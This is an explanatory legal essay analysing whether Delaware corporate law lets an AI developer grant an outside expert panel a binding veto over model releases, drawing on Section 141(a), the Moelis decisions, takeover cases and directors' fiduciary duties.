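# Can a Delaware Company Give an Outside Body a Binding Veto over AI Safety Decisions?

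## Who decides in a Delaware corporation, and what an outside veto would change

An outside veto is the right of a person or body outside a company's board and management to block one of the company's decisions. In AI governance, those decisions are whether to train a new model and whether to release it. Developers stand to earn money from their models, and some have said that people without that interest should have a part in these decisions. How large a part they can have depends mostly on corporate law, which determines who may act for a company and for whose benefit. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the law of Delaware, where most of the largest US companies are incorporated.

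Delaware law gives a company's board of directors the power to make decisions for the company. A board that promises to obey an outsider gives up some of that power, and a court might refuse to enforce the promise, or the next board might withdraw it. Whether the promise holds depends largely on which document contains it and who has the right to enforce it.

### Stockholders, directors and officers

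The stockholders of an American corporation own it but do not run it, as the teaching text on Open Casebook stresses. They elect the directors, and under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the state's main company statute, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. The board also needs stockholders' approval for a few fundamental steps, including most mergers, a sale of substantially all the company's assets, and dissolution, but it does not need their approval to release a product.

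The directors decide everything else. Section 141(a) of the statute puts the corporation's business under the board's management or direction, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors exercise this power as a group, and no director can give orders alone. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides a vote. On a board of seven, four directors can therefore meet and three of them can decide.

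Officers (the chief executive and other senior managers) run the company day to day, and the bylaws or the board set their duties. In practice they would prepare the release of an AI model and might well approve it themselves, but the board can take up the question at any time and can dismiss the officers.

This formal division does not always reflect who holds power. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 13.4 per cent of Meta's stock but 60.6 per cent of the votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. That majority lets him choose the board that manages the company. When Meta planned a new class of shares in 2026, a special committee of directors proposed terms that would have ended his extra votes on his death or departure, but he indicated that he would not support them.

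### How the documents rank

A Delaware corporation is governed by the state's corporation statute, its charter, its bylaws and its board's resolutions, in that order of authority. If two conflict, the higher one controls. The charter, formally called the certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that the company files with the state. The bylaws contain the working rules on meetings, elections and officers. Under the statute, for example, the bylaws normally fix the number of directors, but if the charter fixes it, only a charter amendment can change it. Similarly, a board resolution can set an officer's duties, provided it does not contradict the bylaws.

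Contracts differ slightly because they bind the company to another party, who can sue over a breach. But they still rank below the statute and the charter, so a company cannot use a contract to gain a power that either of them denies it.

Higher-ranking corporate documents are generally harder to change. A board can revoke its own resolution at the next meeting. Stockholders can amend the bylaws, and so can the board if the charter allows it, as charters commonly do. Ordinarily, the board must propose a charter amendment and the stockholders must then approve it. A company needs the other party's agreement to change a contract, though it can also break the contract and face the consequences.

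The rank of the document that grants an outside veto therefore affects both whether the veto is lawful and how long it lasts. Rank also mattered when a pension fund challenged the approval rights that the investment bank Moelis & Company had given its founder by contract. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* (2026) explains that the Delaware Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that the bank could have put much the same rights in its charter.

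### What directors owe

Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders fiduciary duties, which are the duties of someone who manages another's affairs. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, divides these duties into two kinds.

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They must inform themselves of the material facts and critically review what management gives them. Courts step in only for gross negligence, which means a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A charter may also free directors from paying damages for a breach of this duty.

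No charter can do that for the duty of loyalty. Loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the best interests of the corporation and its stockholders, and to put those interests ahead of their own. It also forbids them to break the law for profit.

Judges enforce both duties through a presumption, the business judgment rule. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they act with due care and in good faith, a court will not second-guess their decision, even if it turns out badly. A board that reads the safety reports, hears the objections and releases the model anyway is therefore hard to sue successfully, and so is a board that studies the same reports and withholds the model at great cost. Because the rule protects the directors' own judgment, it is less clear that it protects directors who promised in advance to follow someone else's.

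*Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes a public benefit corporation, or PBC, as a for-profit company whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose, in the later charter documents that Willison (2026) examined, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity".

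### Why the state of incorporation matters

The United States has no general federal company statute. Each state has its own, and a company chooses among them when it files its charter. Under the internal affairs rule, courts across the country apply the chosen state's law to relations among the corporation, its directors, its officers and its stockholders, wherever the company has its headquarters. The US Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that a company might face conflicting demands if several states could regulate these relations. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, but a California judge hearing a dispute over either board's powers would ordinarily apply Delaware law. The rule covers only internal affairs, so safety statutes, consumer law and criminal law can still bind a company wherever it does business.

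A board and stockholders who dislike Delaware law can also try to move the company's legal home to another state, which matters for any veto that rests on Delaware law. ExxonMobil, based near Houston, had been a New Jersey corporation since 1882 when its stockholders approved a move to Texas in May 2026. Duke (2026), in *ExxonMobil shareholders approve moving company's legal home from New Jersey to Texas*, reports that two firms that advise investors opposed the plan because it could make the company harder to sue. Such moves are still fairly rare. Mondaq's *Reincorporation Considerations* counts about 60 US public companies that changed their legal home after the start of 2024, of which about half left Delaware, mostly for Nevada. About two thirds of the Fortune 500 were Delaware corporations at the end of 2024.

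Among the large American developers, Delaware dominates:

- Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since 19 November 2026.
- OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its business now sits in OpenAI Group PBC, a Delaware public benefit corporation under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.
- Meta is an ordinary Delaware business corporation, with Delaware as its state of incorporation in Meta's *Form 4* (2026), a July filing with the federal securities regulator.
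- Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, is also an ordinary Delaware corporation.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the exception. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in February 2026, and Nevada's public records then listed SpaceX as xAI's "managing member", according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026). That title normally belongs to a limited liability company, a looser form than a corporation. SpaceX itself is a Texas corporation.

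An outside veto at xAI would therefore raise questions under Nevada law and probably Texas law, and the Delaware answers would not automatically apply.

### Four things an outsider may hold

Companies that announce outside oversight of their AI models may mean quite different things by it, and only some of these arrangements affect the board's power.

The mildest arrangement is a right to be heard, where outside experts advise the board before it makes the decision itself. Corporate law allows this, and the Delaware Code even encourages it by protecting directors who rely in good faith on an outside expert. The protection applies if the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence.

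A right to information goes further in practice, but it legally leaves the power to decide with the company. Outsiders may test a model before release, see records of incidents, or work inside the company. Anthropic has agreed to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working within the developer. But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing to mean that it will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Embedded evaluators can report a danger, and the company can still carry on. Their access also raises questions of confidentiality and, at a listed company, insider trading.

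If an outsider has a right to block a decision, its refusal binds the company even when every director disagrees, which is where the conflict with Section 141(a) begins. Fan and Nguyen (2025) note in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, often obtain a veto over certain significant corporate actions along with board seats. But those funds are stockholders with their own money at risk, while a panel of safety experts normally owns no shares. The decision the panel would block, whether to put a product on the market, is also about as central to managing an AI company as any decision could be.

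The last possibility is a right to choose directors. This too is a matter of corporate law, but the statute largely settles it by allowing a charter to give the holders of a class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. The outsider must hold a share of a class that has this right. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Electing directors gives the outsider influence over everything the board does but doesn't guarantee any particular decision. The directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, whoever elected them, and they may release a model that the trustees would have held back.

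### The review panel

The legal routes to a veto can be compared by applying each to the same hypothetical case. A Delaware company develops AI models and has published a danger threshold, a level of capability above which it regards a model as hazardous. It has promised in writing to get a review panel's consent before it releases any model over that threshold. The panel consists of five outside experts, none of them a director, officer, employee or stockholder. A new model crosses the threshold. The board wants to release it, and the panel refuses. Without the release, the company would forgo 2 billion dollars of revenue a quarter. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at 16.96 billion dollars, so a company of that size would forgo about an eighth of its sales. The case leaves open whether the panel is right about the model.

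Whichever document contains the promise, the company's lawyers will first ask whether the veto is valid. Delaware courts distinguish a void act, which never had legal effect and cannot be cured, from a voidable one, which stands unless someone challenges it in time. A voidable veto may therefore survive for years because nobody sues.

A valid promise does little good unless somebody can enforce it. The five experts might sue, if the promise gives them a legal right of their own. Stockholders can sometimes bring a derivative suit (a claim on the corporation's behalf, usually against its directors), but those who stand to gain from the release have little reason to pay for a lawsuit to stop it. The people the model might harm have the strongest reason to sue, but a breach of a company's internal rules ordinarily gives them no claim.

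The remedy is another problem. Courts usually make up for a broken promise by awarding the other side the money it lost, but the experts have lost nothing that a court could easily value in money. To hold the model back, they would need an injunction, a court order that forbids the release. They would need it before the public can download the model, because an order after that would accomplish very little.

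The veto's strength also depends on who can repeal it and how quickly. If the board can dissolve the panel one day and release the model the next, the panel can only advise. If repeal requires a stockholder vote, the veto is secure only while the stockholders are willing to forgo 2 billion dollars a quarter. The veto is strongest if repeal requires the panel's own consent, but that is also when a court has the most reason to ask whether the directors had the power to grant it.

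## The rule that the board manages the business

If the company releases its model over the panel's refusal and somebody sues, the judge must first decide whether the directors had the power to promise the panel a veto. That depends on two sentences of the Delaware statute.

### The words of Section 141(a)

The first sentence of Section 141(a) requires that the "business and affairs" of every Delaware corporation "be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The phrase "business and affairs" is broad enough to include releasing a product. The words "under the direction of" let a board leave daily work to officers, provided it keeps the power to direct them.

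The only exceptions to the rule that the board manages the business are those in the corporation statute or the charter. The section does not list bylaws, board resolutions or contracts among the exceptions. Under its second sentence, if a charter takes powers or duties away from the board, the people named in the charter exercise them instead.

Read literally, that omission would outlaw much of ordinary business. A company that signs a ten-year lease has limited what its directors can do for ten years, and companies don't put leases in their charters. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, Laster (2024), a vice chancellor (judge) on the Court of Chancery, the Delaware trial court that hears corporate disputes, called this a puzzle. In much of the case law he surveyed, courts try to separate the few contracts that violate the statute from the many that do not.

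In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court drew a fairly clear line between bylaws that regulate the process by which directors decide, which are allowed, and bylaws that dictate a particular business decision, which are not. The dispute was over a bylaw that would have made a company repay some stockholders' costs of nominating directors. Under this rule, a bylaw could probably require the board to wait thirty days, hear the five experts and record its reasons before releasing a model over the danger threshold, but a bylaw that made the experts' refusal final would probably be invalid.

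### Delegation and abdication

Directors routinely delegate. They rely on officers and outside advisers, and Section 141(c) lets them form committees that act for the board. The review panel cannot be one of these committees, because the statute requires each committee "to consist of 1 or more of the directors". The five experts could advise a safety committee made up of directors, but the directors would still make the decisions, even if they followed the experts' advice every time.

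When a board delegates a decision to an officer, it can still reverse that decision at its next meeting. Delegation becomes abdication when directors give an important decision to somebody else and bind themselves in advance to accept the result. Laster discussed half a dozen cases of this kind, and several involved people outside the company.

In *Field v. Carlisle* (1949), a company agreed to issue shares in exchange for another party's shares and let an appraiser set the ratio within upper and lower limits chosen by the board. The court held that the directors had to determine the value themselves, because they had committed the company before they saw the appraisal. *Jackson v. Turnbull* (1994) had a similar outcome, after a board approved a merger at a minimum price per share and left any further payment to a later appraisal. In the *Bally's* litigation (1997), a company whose only asset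 was a casino gave a management firm uninterrupted control of it. The board could end the contract only if a lawyer advised that keeping it would breach the directors' duties. The court allowed a stockholder's challenge to proceed, largely because the lawyer would be deciding in the board's place.

These cases count against the review panel, because an appraiser is also an outside expert whom a company picks for competence, and in *Field* the board had even limited the appraiser's discretion. One plausible distinction is that Delaware law specifically makes directors responsible for valuing what the company receives for its shares and for approving merger terms, while no section of the statute specifically makes them responsible for product releases, which officers often handle. But the casino case did not depend on a specific statutory task, and releasing its strongest model is at least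 as central to an AI developer as running the casino was to the company in that case.

### How the courts built a test

The usual test comes from *Abercrombie v. Davies*, which the Court of Chancery decided in 1956. Six of the company's ten stockholders could together name eight directors, a majority of the board. They signed an agreement that made those eight directors their "agents" and required all eight to vote at board meetings as any seven of them agreed, or as an arbitrator decided if seven could not agree. One of the six, Ralph Davies, was a director and promised to vote as the agreement required. The other five were corporations, which promised to use their best efforts to make their directors comply. All six agreed to remove any director who did not comply.

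Chancellor Seitz refused to enforce these terms. He considered Davies's promise plainly illegal because Davies, a director, had agreed to vote as others told him. The other directors had personally promised nothing, but Seitz held that the terms were unlawful for them too, because the threat of removal might lead them to vote against their own judgment. Under his test, an agreement is invalid if it largely relieves directors of the duty to use "their own best judgment" in managing the company, or if it tends to substantially restrict their freedom to decide management policy. The Delaware Supreme Court later struck down the whole agreement on a separate ground, that it was an improperly formed voting trust. It did not disturb Seitz's ruling on the directors, and it adopted his test in later cases.

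A board may still sign a contract that makes it expensive to use its authority, as *Grimes v. Donald* (1996) shows. A chief executive's contract allowed him to leave with benefits of up to 20 million dollars if he concluded in good faith that the board had unreasonably interfered with his management. A stockholder argued that the directors had abdicated because they could no longer afford to overrule him. The Court of Chancery called the clause "ill-conceived" but found no abdication, because the contract left the board free to overrule him and pay the benefits. The Supreme Court agreed, reasoning that every business decision rules out others, just as a board that has decided to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles.

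The size of the payment can change that answer. In *Politan v. Masimo* (2023), a chief executive could claim severance of up to $1 billion if only two directors were replaced, and the court allowed a challenge to that arrangement to go forward. An AI developer that wanted to rely on *Grimes* could promise to pay a penalty if it released a model over the panel's refusal. But a $20 million penalty would hardly matter to a company with $2 billion of quarterly revenue at stake, and a penalty large enough to stop the release would start to resemble the severance in *Politan*.

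*Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998) is the most relevant case for a veto over a single subject. Facing a hostile takeover bid, Quickturn's board adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which makes a takeover prohibitively expensive unless the directors cancel it. For six months, newly elected directors could not cancel the plan to let the bidder's deal through. The Delaware Supreme Court held this delay invalid under Section 141(a), even though it limited the board "in only one respect" and only temporarily. The court held that newly elected directors are entitled to the full power to manage, and it considered the restricted subject, a possible sale of the company, fundamentally important. The review panel's veto would also bind directors who had never agreed to it, and it could last much longer than six months.

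### The founder's eighteen approval rights

Ken Moelis was the founder, chief executive and chairman of the investment bank Moelis & Company. In April 2014, one day before the bank's shares began trading, the company signed an agreement with him and three entities he controlled. Under it, the board needed his prior written approval for eighteen kinds of action. These included borrowing more than $20 million, entering a new line of business that required more than $20 million, appointing or removing senior officers, adopting the annual budget, paying dividends, merging, and signing any material contract. The board also needed his approval to change the company's name or fiscal year. Other clauses gave him influence over who sat on the board and its committees.

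Moelis controlled 96.8 per cent of the votes after the share sale. By the 2024 decision, he had sold enough stock to reduce this to 40.4 per cent and owned only about 6.5 per cent of the equity, but his approval rights remained in force. A pension fund that had held shares since 2014 sued in March 2023.

Laster concluded that courts in the earlier cases had followed two steps, though none had set them out expressly. A judge first asks whether the restriction is part of the company's internal governance or of an ordinary commercial contract. If it is commercial, Section 141(a) does not apply. If it is part of governance, the judge uses the *Abercrombie* test to decide whether the restriction substantially prevents the directors from using their own judgment.

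For the first step, he identified seven factors. All are matters of degree, and none is essential.

| Factor | Sign of a commercial contract | Sign of a governance arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in corporate law | Ordinary contract law | A section of the corporation statute deals with this type of agreement |
| The other party | A supplier, customer or lender | An officer, director or stockholder |
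| What the terms regulate | The company's dealings with the other party | How people inside the company may authorise its actions |
| The exchange | Goods, services or money | No evident bargain apart from control |
| Purpose of the restriction | To protect the bargain | Control for its own sake |
| Usual remedy | Damages | A court order to act or not to act |
| Duration | Limited, or the company can end it | Long or indefinite, and hard for the company to end |

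The Moelis agreement was a governance arrangement in every respect. The other parties were insiders, most of the terms were addressed directly to the board, and when the judge asked what the company had received in return, its lawyers could identify very little. The board could not end the agreement, and it needed Moelis's approval to dismiss him as chief executive.

At the second step, the company argued that its founder, Moelis, had only a veto, which left the directors free to vote as they liked, and that he had never used it. Laster rejected both points. He quoted the maxim that "the power to review is the power to decide", and he thought a decade without a refusal suggested that the directors had avoided proposals they expected Moelis to dislike. The veto rights would matter only when the board wanted to act and Moelis objected, and they would then override the directors' judgment. Laster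 therefore found no circumstances in which Moelis could lawfully enforce them.

Laster struck down all eighteen approval rights, but he ruled on them only as a group and left open whether a smaller set might be lawful. He also struck down duties to recommend Moelis's candidates to stockholders, to fill vacancies with people Moelis chose, to get his consent before expanding the board beyond eleven members, and to give his designees a proportionate share of committee seats.

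Three provisions survived. Moelis could name candidates for a majority of the board, and the company had to nominate them and make reasonable efforts to get them elected. The company could meet both obligations, for example by listing the candidates on the voting form, without requiring any director to support them.

A company cannot avoid the rule merely by writing "the company shall not" where the Moelis agreement had "the board shall not". Laster explained that a promise by the company can also be invalid if it concerns a matter the board has to decide. Writing "the company shall not" would help the review panel only if a court accepted that releasing a model is not such a matter.

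### What the Supreme Court decided in 2026

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on 20 January 2026. Justice Gary Traynor wrote for all five justices that the founder's rights were "not void, but voidable" (Bloomberg Government, *Moelis Founder’s Veto Rights Restored by Delaware Top Court*, 2026). The court also held that the pension fund had sued too late.

The court did not decide whether the eighteen approval rights were valid. It reasoned that even if they conflicted with Section 141(a), they would be at most voidable. A challenger who claims that an act is void must now show that the company had no lawful way to reach the same result. The pension fund could not show that, because Moelis & Company could have put comparable rights in its charter.

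The fund then faced the defence of laches, which bars a claim if the claimant waited unreasonably long and the delay would harm the other side. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery on Significant Governance Case* (Stark, 2026) explains that the justices used three years as a guide, by analogy with the time limit for similar legal claims. The Court of Chancery had treated the agreement as a continuing violation, which would have let the fund sue at any time. The Supreme Court held that the claim arose when the parties signed the agreement in 2014, nearly nine years before the suit. The fund's lawyers also lost a $6 million fee award, according to Akin Gump.

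The Supreme Court undid the fund's victory without approving or rejecting the reasoning behind it, including the two-step test. Lower courts can still find that reasoning persuasive, especially since it draws on Supreme Court decisions such as *Quickturn*. They could instead prefer the approach in *Sample v. Morgan* (2007), in which the Court of Chancery upheld a promise not to issue new shares for five years without an investor's consent. The judge in that case thought courts should generally test such contracts under the directors' fiduciary duties rather than Section 141(a). Laster considers *Sample* an outlier.

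The older cases are now less secure. In *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, Laster (2026) argued that *Abercrombie*, *Quickturn* and related decisions had treated restrictions outside the charter as void, and that it was hard to see how they remained good law on that point. He was describing the effect of a ruling that reversed him, although he also welcomed the change. His argument mainly concerns the consequence of a conflict with Section 141(a), so courts could still use the *Abercrombie* test to decide whether a conflict exists.

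The Goosehead case also shows why the distinction matters in practice. An insurance company and one of its stockholders had agreed to a settlement that kept a narrower set of approval rights for the founding owners. Laster could not approve the settlement while those rights might be void, because not even a court can make a void act valid. The Supreme Court's ruling removed that obstacle, and he approved the settlement in June 2026.

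### Applying the two steps to the review panel

The best argument that the panel's veto is a governance arrangement is that it makes the company's decision to release its own product conditional on the consent of five experts. The company may pay the experts for their time, but the veto does not protect that payment or anything they have bought. Its only purpose is to control the release, and only an injunction would give the experts what the company promised them. If the promise has no end date and the company cannot cancel it, its duration also suggests a governance arrangement.

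It helps the company's case that the experts are neither insiders nor stockholders, and that no section of the statute deals with expert panels. (Section 122(18), the legislature's response to the 2024 decision, validates many governance contracts, but only those with current or prospective stockholders.) But the appraisers in *Field* and *Jackson* were outsiders too, and the courts still found that the boards had given away too much authority.

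The best argument on the other side compares the veto to a lender's covenant. A loan agreement can put a company in default if it pays a dividend or buys back its shares without the bank's consent. Both are decisions for the board, and the bank is an outsider, yet nobody thinks these terms breach Section 141(a), since they protect the bank's right to repayment. An AI developer may also have commercial reasons for a safety veto. Customers, insurers and investors may deal with it more readily if they know that it cannot release a hazardous model on its own authority. The veto also covers only one kind of transaction and leaves the rest of the business to the board. On this view, the directors use their power to manage by making a credible promise, much as the company in *Sample* did when it gave an investor control over new shares.

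The main weakness in the comparison is that a bank that restricts dividends has lent money, whereas the experts have nothing comparable at stake. The company could address this by placing the restriction in a contract with somebody who does. For example, an insurer might agree to cover harm caused by new models only if the panel had approved their release. The restriction would then protect a real bargain and end with the policy, so it would probably pass the first step. But the company could give up the insurance and release the model anyway. The more a veto resembles an ordinary commercial term, the more likely the company can break it and accept the consequences.

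A separate promise to the five experts, with no larger bargain behind it, looks to me more like governance than commerce.

 

If a court agreed, it would move to the second step and ask how much of the directors' judgment the veto removes. The company could reply that the board still sets the danger threshold, decides what to train, and sells every model below the threshold without anyone's approval. Moelis, by contrast, had to approve almost everything. But in *Quickturn*, the court held that a six-month restriction on one subject was too much because the subject was so important, and a refusal that costs 2 billion dollars a quarter is hard to call minor. The veto also takes effect only when the directors want to release the model and the experts disagree, and Laster gave the same reason for finding that the founder's rights had no lawful use. A contractual veto would therefore be at serious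 risk if a stockholder challenged it promptly.

### Who objects, and when

The company itself may raise the objection. In *Chapin v. Benwood Foundation* (1979), the trustees of a Delaware nonstock corporation had agreed on the number of trustees and each trustee's successor. Three later voted to rescind the agreement, and the trustees asked the court to declare that it had never bound them. The court did so under Section 141(a). An AI company's board could try the same argument against its own review panel. Since such a promise is now probably voidable at worst, the panel's experts could answer that a company that has advertised its panel for years should not be allowed to disown it. The 2026 ruling concerned a stockholder's delay and did not settle whether that answer would succeed.

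If a stockholder sues within a few months of the promise, laches is unlikely to help the company, and the judge will probably have to decide whether the veto conflicts with Section 141(a). If nobody sues for more than three years, a challenge to the veto as written will probably fail, even if it would have succeeded at the start. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) advises stockholders to challenge a different kind of restriction, invalid bylaws on the nomination of directors, promptly after adoption. The Moelis agreement had been public since 2014, so a developer that wants time to protect its panel should publish the full terms when it signs them.

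Akin Gump points out that stockholders can still bring a challenge based on specific circumstances after the time for attacking the agreement itself has passed. A stockholder who did not challenge the panel for five years could therefore still sue the first time it blocked a release, and ask the judge to decide whether that particular block was lawful.

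## Directors' fiduciary duties as a second limit

A veto that survives Section 141(a) can still fail on fiduciary grounds. Delaware courts ask first whether directors had the legal power to act, and then whether they used that power consistently with their fiduciary duties. The directors might therefore have the power to promise the review panel a veto and still breach their duties by granting it, or later by obeying it.

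The classic statement of the second test is in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc* (1971). A group of stockholders was campaigning to replace Chris-Craft's management, and the directors responded by moving the annual meeting from 11 January 1972 to 8 December 1971, which left the group little time to win votes. The directors argued that they had complied strictly with the statute. Justice Herrmann wrote that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible", and the Delaware Supreme Court restored the January date. The stockholders had sued within five days of hearing about the change, and the court did not expect them to have anticipated it. On that reasoning, stockholders need not sue over a veto in advance merely because directors might misuse it.

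### Granting, obeying and overriding

A stockholder could challenge the directors for granting the veto, for obeying a refusal they think is wrong, or for overriding one. The standard of review determines how closely a judge would examine the directors' decision. Laster (2018) explains the main standards in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*. Under the business judgment rule, the stockholder must first prove disloyalty or a lack of care. If the stockholder succeeds, the directors must prove that their actions were entirely fair. In some situations, courts apply an intermediate standard, enhanced scrutiny, which requires directors to show that they had a valid corporate purpose and acted within a range of reasonableness.

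The business judgment rule would protect most grants. The directors normally gain nothing personally from a safety panel, and they can point to customers, insurers or recruits who value it. But a stockholder might show that they were grossly careless, for instance because they never asked how a refusal could harm the company. Section 102(b)(7) allows the charter to free directors from damages for such carelessness, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James, but a court could still issue an injunction against the veto.

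The grant would be much harder to defend if the directors made it to protect themselves. Suppose investors who want faster releases nominate a rival slate of directors, and the existing board creates the panel a week before the vote so that its policy will outlast it. A judge could well find the grant inequitable under *Schnell*.

Obeying a refusal is more delicate, because the directors now believe that the release would be good for the company. They may still decide that keeping the promise is worth more than 2 billion dollars a quarter, since customers rely on it and a breach would make the next promise worthless. The business judgment rule protects that decision. But if the minutes record only that the panel refused and the company had no choice, a stockholder can argue that the directors made no decision for the rule to protect. A careful board would meet, discuss the refusal and vote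 on whether to comply, even if it considers itself bound.

Directors who override the panel break the company's contract, but that is not in itself a breach of fiduciary duty. Companies sometimes decide that paying damages is better than performing. A stockholder who sued over the release would have to show something worse, such as a conflict of interest or a conscious disregard of danger.

### Two promises that tied directors' hands

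The main authorities on promises that conflict with fiduciary duties come from takeover fights. In 1993 the entertainment company Paramount agreed to merge with Viacom. Quimbee's *Paramount Communications Inc. v. QVC Network Inc* lists the terms that protected the deal: Paramount would not seek other offers, with some exceptions; it would owe Viacom $100 million if the merger failed; and Viacom received an option on Paramount stock. QVC, a television shopping company, then bid about $10.2 billion against Viacom's $9.4 billion, according to the Roanoke Times' *Court Decides in Favor of QVC* (1993). Paramount's directors stayed with Viacom and argued, among other things, that the agreement prevented them from negotiating with QVC.

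The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Paramount and Viacom in *Paramount Communications Inc. v. QVC Network Inc.* (1994), where Chief Justice Veasey reasoned that directors cannot contract away their fiduciary duties. A contract term is invalid to the extent that it requires a board to act in a way that limits the exercise of those duties, so Viacom never had an enforceable right to stop Paramount from talking to other bidders. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Ruling Hands QVC Big Win in Battle for Paramount* (1993) reported that the court had in effect ordered an auction, and that Viacom stood to lose its termination fee and options worth $500 million.

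The same court went further in *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003). NCS was an insolvent supplier of pharmacy services to nursing homes. In July 2002, Genesis offered to pay NCS's creditors in full and give its stockholders Genesis shares worth about $1.60 for each NCS share. Omnicare, a competitor, had just proposed $3 a share in cash, provided it could first examine the business. Genesis set a deadline of midnight on 28 July, and NCS's board accepted the Genesis offer.

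Genesis had insisted on terms that made the outcome certain. NCS had to put the merger to a stockholder vote even if its board stopped supporting it, and two founders with more than 65 per cent of the votes promised to vote in favour. Genesis also refused to include a fiduciary out, a clause that would have let the directors withdraw if keeping the agreement would breach their duties. In October, Omnicare made an irrevocable offer of $3.50 a share. NCS's board changed its recommendation but could no longer affect the result.

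In *Omnicare, Inc. v. NCS Healthcare, Inc.* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court held by three votes to two that these protections were invalid because the agreement had no effective fiduciary out. The directors had known that Omnicare would probably bid again, but in the majority's view they had left themselves unable to act "at a time the board's own judgment is most important". The ruling reopened the bidding, and Omnicare eventually paid $5.50 a share.

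Chief Justice Veasey, who had written the *QVC* opinion, dissented. *Omnicare's Silver Lining* (Laster, 2012) recounts his argument that Genesis would have made no deal without the lock-up, and that "certainty itself has value" because a buyer may pay more for it. Justice Steele also dissented, objecting to rules that stop unconflicted parties from binding themselves in advance. Most commentators agreed with the dissenters. Laster defended part of the ruling, arguing that a board that cannot lawfully grant a complete lock-up is better able to refuse one in a negotiation.

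### Does the reasoning reach a product release?

The wording of *QVC* is broad enough to cover any contract, but read literally, it would create the same problem for a ten-year lease as Section 141(a) does. If every contract let directors back out whenever they found a better deal, few people would sign one with a Delaware company.

Courts also have more reason to scrutinize takeovers than product releases. Laster explains that courts use enhanced scrutiny where a board acts alone, where conflicts of interest may be present, and where subtle biases can affect even independent directors. Directors who negotiate a merger may be protecting their jobs, and stockholders cannot elect a new board to undo the sale. In *Omnicare*, the agreement also determined the outcome of a stockholder vote before it took place. A decision to hold back a model does not deprive stockholders of a vote, and the company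 can usually reconsider it next quarter.

On the other hand, the panel's veto binds directors in advance, which is what troubled the *Omnicare* majority. The company foresees that its directors may someday want to release a dangerous model, and it commits them now to accepting the panel's decision. The veto might last for decades, whereas the merger agreement bound NCS's board for a few months.

A court would therefore probably apply the business judgment rule to the grant. *QVC* would become important later, if the experts asked a judge to enforce the veto against an unwilling board. The company could then argue that its directors now believe the release is in the company's best interests and that no contract can require them to act against that belief. The experts would answer that this argument would excuse the company from almost any promise it came to regret. Neither *QVC* nor *Omnicare*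 settles the dispute, because both decisions concerned the sale of a company and stockholders' interest in a better price.

The dissenters' point about certainty is arguably stronger for a safety veto than for the merger. Genesis wanted certainty to protect a deal that had value of its own. With the veto, certainty is nearly all the company has to offer, because customers and regulators gain little from a promise the directors can drop when it becomes expensive.

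### What a fiduciary out would do to the veto

A cautious lawyer would probably advise the company to add a fiduciary out. The company might then promise to release no model over the threshold without the panel's consent, unless the directors conclude in good faith that withholding the model would breach their duties. This exception would answer the main objection from *Omnicare*, but it would also give the directors a way to release a model after the panel had refused consent, which is what the veto exists to prevent.

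How easily the directors could use the clause depends on its wording. If it applies only when withholding the model would *breach* their duties, they should rarely be able to use it. The business judgment rule protects a board that holds back a profitable product for considered reasons, so a lawyer could seldom honestly advise that the directors must release the model. The exception might be a company that will go bankrupt without it. But if the clause applies whenever the directors believe that withholding the model "would be inconsistent with" their duties, a loss of $2 billion a quarter gives them a plausible reason to use it every time.

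The company could make the clause harder to use by requiring a vote of the independent directors, thirty days' notice to the panel and a published statement of reasons. These steps leave the final decision with the board, but they make an override public and delay it, giving the experts, regulators or the press time to respond.

A company can also restrict the fiduciary out too tightly. *Omnicare* called for an "effective" fiduciary out, and in the *Bally's* casino case the court objected to one that the directors could use only if a lawyer approved. An out that depended on the panel's agreement, or on an opinion that no lawyer would give, might not keep the veto valid. If the out is effective, the panel can delay and embarrass a determined board but cannot finally stop it.

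### Relying on the experts' opinion

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, so directors who agree with the panel have a strong defence. Suppose the panel reports that the new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the directors believe the report and hold the model back. A stockholder who later proves that the report was mistaken would still have a very weak claim against them.

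Section 141(e) fits less well when the directors think the panel is wrong, because it protects them only when they rely on the experts' opinion, not when they merely comply with the experts' decision. In the hypothetical case, the board wants to release the model, so its members could not easily claim afterwards that they had trusted the panel's analysis. They would instead need the business judgment rule and a reason of their own for keeping the promise.

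The statute requires the expert to be chosen "by or on behalf of the corporation". If a university or the panel's existing members appoint new experts, the panel becomes more independent of management, but the directors may find it harder to show that the company selected those experts with care. The company could reduce this problem by checking each appointee's qualifications.

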